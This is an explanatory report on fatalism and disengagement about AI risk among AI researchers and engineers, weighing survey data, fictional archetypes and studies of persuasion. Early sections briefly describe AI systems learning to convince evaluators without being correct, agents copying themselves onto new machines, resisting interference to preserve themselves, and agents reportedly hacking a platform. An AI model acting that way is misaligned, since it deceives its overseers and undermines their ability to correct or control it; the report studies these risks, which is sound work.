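# Fatalism and disengagement about AI risk among technically literate people

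## What counts as disengagement from AI risk among people who understand AI?

Disengagement from AI risk means knowing that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe and doing nothing to reduce the danger, whatever the reason. The word implies no blame, since staying out may be sensible if the danger is small or if other problems deserve the effort more. This report covers technically literate people, meaning those who build, study or professionally use AI or software and can follow technical claims about it. Some of them have devoted their careers to the problem, but many others know the same arguments and have carried on as before.

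In a mid-2022 survey, about half of the machine-learning researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Yet little of the field's public discussion reflected that belief, and by 2023 the mismatch was already puzzling observers. Those who found it alarming suggested that researchers were waiting for an unmistakable signal, judging future systems by the harmless ones they knew, or thinking about extinction with the detachment people have toward myths. Others replied that survey answers may not reflect settled beliefs. AI has changed a great deal since then, but both explanations still apply.

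### AI risk, alignment and loss of control

AI risk is the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Harms such as job losses and biased decisions are separate, and a person can care about them without having a view on catastrophe. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025) quotes a student at the table of Berkeley's AI safety club who had heard the argument about doom but worried more that AI was "automating a lot of our thinking away".

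*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires three conditions at once. A system must have abilities that could defeat human oversight, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities, while an agent with access to cloud computing could, in principle, set up new machines and copy itself onto them.

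Newcomers usually find the tendency the hardest part to believe, since nobody sets out to build a disobedient machine. But developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case involves malice or requires anything like a human motive.

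Instrumental convergence is an argument for why wrong goals could be dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the thesis that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any objective. If so, a very capable system with a slightly mistaken goal could end up working against the people trying to correct it.

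Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend. Those intentions can conflict, so a system that serves its developer perfectly may serve everyone else badly. Alignment also differs from control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly does what its developers want will stay controllable. But strong enough safeguards might also contain a system that is not aligned.

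Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the term is used loosely. The journalist Will Heaven complained on the radio programme Science Friday that it means "so many different things to different people", and surveys define it differently or leave it undefined. So two engineers who both say that AGI is far off may be making quite different predictions.

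Experts disagree about how likely we are to lose control of AI. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of relevant properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They thought no study gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a tendency to dismiss the problem is unlikely to explain their modest verdict.

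However, their evidence stops at models from mid-2025. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) described AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning and said it had become a major practical challenge for safety testing. By September the subject had reached the general news, where *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported on the concern that followed when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An engineer who made up her mind in 2023 and has not looked since is relying on much less evidence than is now available.

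### What engagement looks like

Engagement means taking part in something meant to reduce AI risk. It includes research on alignment or policy, choosing or leaving an employer because of the danger, speaking up at work or in public, donating, voting with the issue in mind, and organising others.

Some of these acts require much more sacrifice than others. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, both of whom run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Evidently, a person can warn about the technology while building it, so signing counts as engagement but reveals little about the rest of the signer's working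 life. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power. Others have protested publicly, including demonstrators who marched through San Francisco in July 2026 under the name "Stop the AI Race".

People who are engaged may disagree about what helps. One engineer might join a frontier AI company to make its models safer while another leaves it to avoid speeding it up, and each may think the other is doing harm. People can also give up on one approach without disengaging. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told Kaste that he had spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well. He has since given up on solving alignment and co-wrote a book urging humanity to stop.

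Motive makes some cases hard to classify. An engineer may test models for dangerous behaviour only because the job was open and paid well. Calling him disengaged would be odd, so the purpose of the work has to count for more than the feelings of the person doing it. By the same rule, an engineer who worries constantly about AI risk but does nothing about it is disengaged.

### Five ways of staying out

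The following five fictional engineers are hard to tell apart from the outside. They all know the arguments about AI risk, write software for a living and do nothing about the danger.

Hanneke writes compilers and thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely because she sees AI as a tool that people can switch off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar view among AI experts, "AI as controllable tool", as opposed to "AI as uncontrollable agent". If Hanneke is disengaged because she thinks the risk is low, she should give the same low estimate in private as in public, and she should be able to name a result that would raise it. If such a result arrives and she raises her estimate but still does nothing, something else had been keeping her disengaged.

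Femi builds payment systems and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, as does a friend who left to do alignment research. He spends his free evenings raising money for malaria nets because children are dying of malaria now. People who rank another problem above AI risk normally do something about that problem, so the evidence to look for is how they spend their time and money. If Femi did nothing for either cause, his ranking would do little to explain why he doesn't work on AI risk.

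Joaquín, who runs a small start-up, thinks disaster is about as likely as not and that nothing he does will change the odds. This is fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. Jonathan Liu, a real founder whom Kaste met at a demo night in San Francisco, put the chance of doom at around 50% and smiled as he said it. Asked why, he answered that "there's nothing we can do about it". One could test Joaquín by offering him an action that he accepts would work. If he takes it, his sense of powerlessness was holding him back, but if he finds a new objection, powerlessness was probably not his only reason for doing nothing. This would not show whether he is sincere about the danger, for which private decisions are better evidence than remarks at parties. The economist James Miller, also in Kaste's report, has put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition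 because he expects superhuman AI either to end civilisation within a few years or, with great luck, to offer him a safer treatment.

Dorota maintains hospital databases and distrusts the people who warn about AI. When executives with a product to sell talk about extinction, she dismisses it as advertising. She may have no estimate of the risk, because she has judged the speaker without considering the claim. Hearing the same claim from a different person, in different words, would help show whether she rejects the claim itself. Suppose she scoffs at "existential risk" when a chief executive brings it up, but agrees with a hospital safety inspector that nobody should hand critical equipment to software that might resist being shut down. In that case, she objects mostly to the source and the framing.

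Wen works on training runs at a frontier AI company. He is frightened but says nothing in meetings, partly because he would forfeit a large block of shares if he lost his job this year. In any survey his manager could read, he would look like Hanneke. Comparing what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously can tell the two apart. One recent survey weakly suggests that these answers differ. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The figure comes from the agency's own study, and the question was so broad that a worker who kept quiet about an inflated accuracy claim counts the same as one who fears catastrophe. The survey makes it plausible that there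 are people like Wen, but it doesn't show how many.

Real people will mix these states. Wen may keep quiet partly because he thinks, like Joaquín, that speaking would achieve nothing. Femi may have started out suspicious of the people warning about AI risk and found his other cause later. Some people will have no stable view and will change their answer whenever the question is reworded, so a survey with fixed categories will misclassify them. The differences still matter in practice, because better evidence of danger might persuade Hanneke to engage but would do nothing for Wen, who is already convinced.

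### Reasons, causes and truth

Asking people for their reasons is a useful way to sort them, but the reason someone gives can differ from the cause of their behaviour. They may be hiding something, or they may not know the cause themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an act, reasons for which someone does it, and reasons that explain it but neither favour it nor motivate the person. In one of its examples, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If the tax reduces child obesity, that fact favours the tax despite her bad motive. Similarly, Wen's shares may explain his silence even though they do not justify it, and there might be a good argument for silence that he has never considered.

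The case for honest ignorance comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their examples, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, researchers asked passers-by to evaluate items of clothing laid out in a row in random order. People strongly favoured the item furthest to the right. When asked why, they gave other reasons. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

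The experiment shows that people can fluently explain their own choice and be mistaken. It does not show that engineers are wrong about themselves, because choosing a career, which people may consider for years, is very different from choosing a garment from a table. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, covers only the reasoning that speakers express, which "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion".

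To learn what causes people to doubt AI risk, researchers need comparisons. They might check whether doubt is more common among people who own shares in AI companies, or track whether the same people's views shift when they change jobs. Even then the result can be ambiguous, because owning shares may lead people to doubt the danger, but people who already doubt it will also be more willing to take the shares.

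Even if the research clearly showed that Hanneke's confidence came from her shareholding, it would not follow that AI is dangerous. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains why this kind of argument so often fails. Unreliable methods, such as wishful thinking or consulting a magic eight-ball (a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random), still produce true beliefs some of the time. Discovering that a belief came from such a method may show that the person has no justification for it. To show that the belief is probably false, one would need to show that it came from a method that is wrong much more often than it is right, and such methods are rare.

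Some philosophers think a belief's history matters more than this allows. Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that the history stops mattering only when solid independent evidence supports the belief. Nazi Germany's early campaign against smoking gives us no reason to doubt that tobacco is harmful, because independent medical evidence shows that it is. Without such evidence, a belief's history can reasonably lower our confidence in it. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and we then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, it is reasonable to stop taking the claim seriously, even though it could still be true.

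AI risk falls between the cigarette and the tapped phone. The available arguments and experiments do not yet settle how large the danger is, so people rely on the judgement of experts. Hanneke's shares are a fair reason to give less weight to her bare opinion. But if she argues that monitoring would catch a misbehaving system before it did serious damage, pointing to her finances does not answer the argument. It is just as fair to give less weight to the bare opinions of people who sound the alarm, some of whom are paid by organisations that exist because of it. Joaquín's fatalism may well have begun in exhaustion, but he could still be right about how little he can do.

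## How many AI researchers worry about catastrophe, and how many make it a priority?

In one large survey of AI researchers, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of something about as bad, at 5% or more. In another, about 3% gave existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both results can be right, because the researchers were answering different questions. Together they give a rough idea of how many researchers think a catastrophe is possible without making it a priority. Neither team asked people why they do nothing about the danger, so the results can't distinguish those who doubt it from those who have given up.

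### What worries researchers most

The 3% figure comes from a survey that a University College London (UCL) team ran in June and July 2024, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the online archive arXiv since 2020, emailed a random 99,516 of them, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 71% had PhDs, so the results describe academics better than they describe engineers at frontier AI companies.

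The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Of those invited, 5.3% (5,318) finished it, and the analysis includes 4.3% (4,260). A low response rate doesn't make a survey wrong, but the people who answered could differ considerably from those who didn't, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that they differ somewhat.

Respondents could write a free-text answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 did. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. They labelled 3.4% as existential risk (one example was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction") and 4.0% as alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, stressed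 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk did not make the top ten.

Existential risk came 16th, but the ranking depends a good deal on how the team divided the answers into categories. With 51 categories, none scored very high. Bias, which has a large research field of its own, got 4.5%, and privacy got 4.0%. Existential risk and alignment are separate categories, although a fear of rogue AI fits both. If no answer carried both labels, the two together come to 7.4%, just ahead of jobs in fourth place. If every answer about existential risk also carried the alignment label, the total is 4.0%.

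Some fears of catastrophe may also have been counted in other categories. A researcher who most fears terrorists using AI to design a virus would presumably be counted under malicious use, and Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they had in mind. Adding the categories for disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears to the other two gives 12% at most. So, leaving malicious use aside, at least seven in eight respondents worried most about something other than advanced AI escaping control or wiping people out.

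O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. A question about a person's single greatest worry can't support that inference. Someone might expect superintelligence within ten years, think it quite dangerous, and still write "misinformation" because an election is coming up. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with seeing AI as normal technology.

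Another 24% disagreed that AGI is inevitable and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, the figures were 2% and 10%. This makes sense, because people who doubt that AGI will ever exist have little reason to fear that it will kill them and good reason to be annoyed by repeated claims that it is coming.

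However, the people who called AGI inevitable were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) adds that they more often thought AI had more benefits than risks overall. So worry about extinction and enthusiasm for speed are both most common in the same group, though perhaps not in the same people, since about 19 in 20 of that group named some other worry. Persuading a sceptical engineer that AGI is coming could therefore just as easily make her impatient for it as cautious about it.

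Believing that AGI is inevitable also doesn't commit a researcher to a particular date or method. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller poll of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 members who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher can agree with them and still think that AGI is inevitable through some other method, perhaps in the distant future.

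Karanam reports that industry researchers, who have salaries and shares at stake, were about as likely as academics to worry about existential risk (about 3% in both groups). But they were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). This is weak evidence that working for a company doesn't stop people from fearing extinction, and it is weaker still for people like Wen, because few of the respondents will have worked where he does.

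About 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official poll.

### The 5% estimate and the argument about its framing

The higher figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, including in the mid-2022 survey that puzzled observers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very large numbers.

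The team also put two variants of the question to other randomly chosen respondents. One limited the forecast to the next 100 years and again produced a median of 5%. The other covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people failing to control AI, and its median was 10%. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, so the medians are in the wrong order. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if a few extra words can double the median, most people were probably giving an impression rather than calculating.

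Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted careful analysis of each risk instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

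Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject "should definitely have at least one survey". In a longer defence, *FAQ*, Grace (2025) adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, everyone else would have a good reason to relax. Her surveys show that it is false, even if the individual forecasts are poor.

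Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to only part of the questionnaire. The question with the 5% median did not require anyone to assume that human-level machines will exist, and a researcher who thought them impossible could answer zero. His complaint about emphasis is harder to rebut. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is a serious possibility, even to a person who has never considered it. The UCL team avoided this by letting respondents write their own answers. Asking about worries is also slightly leading, though, and only 1.4% of those who answered wrote that nothing worried them.

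Grace has good evidence that people who already feared AI were not keener to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the team paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who began finished. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on activists.

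But the same finding also supports Dietterich's view. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and people at or near that level still gave an estimate of 5%. An estimate made on the spot reflects a person's first impression, but it is a poor guide to how large the risk is. It is unsurprising when the person who gave it goes back to work and never mentions it again.

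Small probabilities are also hard to express. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this undermines her result. She says that the effect had appeared only once to her knowledge, and that a person who meant one in a million but felt obliged to type a whole number would surely have typed 0 or 1 instead of 5. I find no fault with that argument, but it doesn't show that the exact figure is accurate.

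More importantly, Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to extinction, because the question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she has the impression that AI researchers are commonly more concerned about things other than extinction. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates what respondents said.

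She also criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, 4% against her 15%. This overstates the difference, because her 15% includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4% covers only the responses that the UCL team analysed. Her rate is still clearly higher when both surveys count everyone who reached the end, at 14% against 5.3%. But her sample also has gaps. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might well have put other harms first.

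### How a 5% median fits with a 3% share

Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions. Each gives a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, and then names one greatest worry about AI.

| Probability given | Researchers | Greatest worry is extinction | Greatest worry is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 28 | 1 | 27 |
| 75% | 12 | 2 | 10 |
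| Total | 100 | 3 | 97 |

The median estimate among the 100 people is 5%, and the mean is 16%, close to the real mean. Yet only three of them name extinction as their greatest worry. These results are compatible because people could name only one greatest worry, and someone can think extinction is possible but worry more about something else.

In this imaginary group, 37 people put the chance of catastrophe at one in five or higher but worry more about something else. Anyone who multiplied a 20% chance by the loss of the whole human race would surely put it first. Some of the 37 may not base their worry on that calculation, because worry tends to follow what is close and certain. A researcher who reviews fake images every week, for example, will think of misinformation first. Others may not believe the number they gave. The real share of such people could also be smaller than in the table,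 because different people took the two surveys, and the UCL respondents might have given lower probabilities if asked.

Many AI scientists have mixed feelings about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and statistically grouped those with similar patterns of answers. The largest group (40.9%) was ambivalent, meaning that its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and only 0.2% were indifferent.

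Bao and colleagues were studying AI's effects on society in general, so their ambivalent scientists do not necessarily fear a catastrophe. But ambivalence may be a reason people stay out of campaigns about AI. Unlike someone who sees large risks and no benefits, a person who expects AI to cure diseases and also to do serious damage may find that every campaign asks her to give up something she wants.

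### Have views moved since 2023?

AI Impacts has asked researchers almost the same questions in each survey, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The team ran another survey in 2024, which might have shown whether the estimate had changed. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", and the notice was unchanged in June 2026.

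Newer figures look much more alarming. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) covered a July 2026 study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of 10% or more.

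The headline said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which is a different claim. If every expert gives a 20% chance, the average is 20%, but all of them think it could happen. The definition of catastrophe matters even more. It included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed. An expert could expect several such catastrophes and still think human extinction is very unlikely.

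*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a question about policy, and people can want a slowdown because they worry about job losses or the concentration of power as well as extinction. The nearest UCL question was whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and people can disagree with that without wanting a slowdown. The majority figure should also be treated with caution until we know who was invited to take the survey and what the other answer options were.

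The choice of whom to survey can alone change a result greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered when the organisers asked them a version of the AI Impacts question.

Before the event, the attendees' median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) acknowledges that people who attend an event about existential risk are not typical, and that the question was worded differently and asked at a different time.

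The figures of 5%, 21% and "more than half" come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show a rising trend. The events of 2026 probably changed some minds, but to measure the change, someone would have to ask a similar group of researchers the old question again.

### From concern to action

Public behavior has changed more visibly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI progress might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

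The request is modest, since the signatories want slowing down to become possible but did not promise to slow down themselves. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. A junior engineer also risks little by signing when her own chief scientist has signed too. Even so, more than a thousand insiders said under their own names that the danger is real, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only outsiders and cranks believe in it.

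By September the leaders were speaking more bluntly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a genuine loss of control "is entirely possible if we do not act". But an executive's warning doesn't show what the average researcher does.

The people who work on reducing the danger are hard to count, partly because it is unclear which work qualifies. An engineer who stops a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes works on safety in some sense, but may never have thought about loss of control. Grace's survey gives a rough upper limit for published AI researchers. She reasons that almost anyone who works on existential risk from AI would say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine".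 Only 10.3% of respondents chose it. The share who work on the problem must be smaller, because many people take a particular interest in a subject without working on it.

If 3.4% of all 165,226 authors on the UCL team's list worried most about existential risk, that would be about 5,600 researchers, nearly five times the number who signed the July statement. The estimate is crude because few people replied, and the two groups overlap only partly. But it suggests that thousands of researchers may already put this danger first without having signed any public statement about it.

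A far larger group thinks a catastrophe is possible but does not make it a priority. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more, and about one in ten had a particular interest in the subject. Even if everyone with a particular interest was in that half, about four in ten respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such an outcome and had no particular interest in the subject. Some of them may be doing useful work anyway, and some, like Femi, may have found a cause they consider more urgent. Many had hardly thought about the risk before the survey.

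## Would knowing the arguments better change their minds?

AI researchers who have hardly thought about catastrophe may stay out of AI safety partly because nobody has told them why other people worry. Many don't know the field's basic vocabulary, and newcomers often become more worried after hearing about it for an hour. This ignorance is easier to fix than a conflict of interest. But people are less likely to change their minds in response to arguments they already know well, and well-informed experts still disagree after months of discussion.

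### Knowledge and concern among 111 experts

Field's survey, which contrasted AI as a "controllable tool" with AI as an "uncontrollable agent", directly tested the link between knowledge and concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

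The two labels describe answers that tended to go together. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

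One of the four safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to preserve itself. Someone who hasn't heard this argument may reasonably wonder why software would resist being turned off.

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract describes this as the share who had "heard of" the idea, but that share must be at least 37%, because 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

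The better people knew the idea, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was more striking for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

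Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people read about what worries them, so the concern may have come first. The sample also included at most ten AI safety researchers, mainly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry respondents 3.57.

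Such a small group can have a large effect on a correlation. Safety researchers' answers about overstated risk were about 1.5 standard deviations lower than everyone else's. If they make up 8% of the sample and their knowledge of instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations higher, those two gaps would produce a correlation of about −0.17 even if knowledge made no difference among the other 92%. The gap in knowledge is a guess, but the example shows why it would help to see the correlation without the safety researchers.

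Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Given how few knew the term, at least about one in seven must have accepted something like the idea without knowing its name. Others may have encountered only a caricature of the argument. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described AGI becoming conscious and trying "to eliminate humans like many movies". Anyone who thinks safety researchers believe this has rejected a much weaker argument than the one the researchers make.

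### What happens when people hear the arguments

Field also ran an experiment, which avoids the problem of worried people choosing to read more. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages warned about technology: one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, one by the technologist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a comparison. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant effect, and the four passages produced similar responses.

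This doesn't show that arguments have no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is little time to change a view an engineer may have held for years. Even the most vivid passage may have lacked an effective response to the danger, and experiments suggest that frightening messages work better when they include one. Some readers also understood the passage but found it unconvincing. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and explaining safety terms would not answer that objection.

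The hour-long Harvard event on existential risk had a clearer effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares opened it with a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He then talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

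*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 attendees' answers before and after the event. The table shows how their estimates of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment changed.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
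| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 |

Newcomers became more concerned, but self-described experts did not. There were only ten experts, and two people lowering their estimates could easily be chance. Participants were also rating their exposure to arguments about existential risk rather than their technical knowledge, so a novelist who had read widely on the subject could choose "expert level" while an engineer who trained models might not. The experts may also have stayed put because they had already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account, rather than because they found them weak.

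Before the event, attendees who had heard a great deal about the subject gave estimates similar to those of attendees who had heard little. If knowledge made people worry, the better-informed attendees should have given higher estimates. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the newcomers were probably more worried than newcomers elsewhere, which could hide a real effect of knowledge.

Soares, a campaigner presenting his own book, also had a stake in the result. The polling was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate how persuasive the event was. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot for one evening. Nobody checked whether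 these changes lasted.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, did check this in earlier, longer conversations. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. According to the project's archive, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates later said that the invitation did not mention AI safety, so researchers worried about it had no special reason to accept. But few people replied, and Gates thought those who did were unusually friendly.

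About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked them about two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Some expected ordinary testing to catch the problems, while others thought developers would not give a system the kind of objective that causes them.

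Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway, and some people may have exaggerated the interview's effect to be friendly. Even if the answers are accurate, about seven in ten of those whose beliefs changed did nothing new at work. So a good conversation may change a researcher's beliefs without ending their disengagement.

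Their reasons help explain the gap. Interest in working on alignment came up with 55 people, of whom 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Such examples are much easier to find today. Many also assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with the danger. Learning how few people work on alignment might correct that assumption, but a better explanation of instrumental convergence would not.

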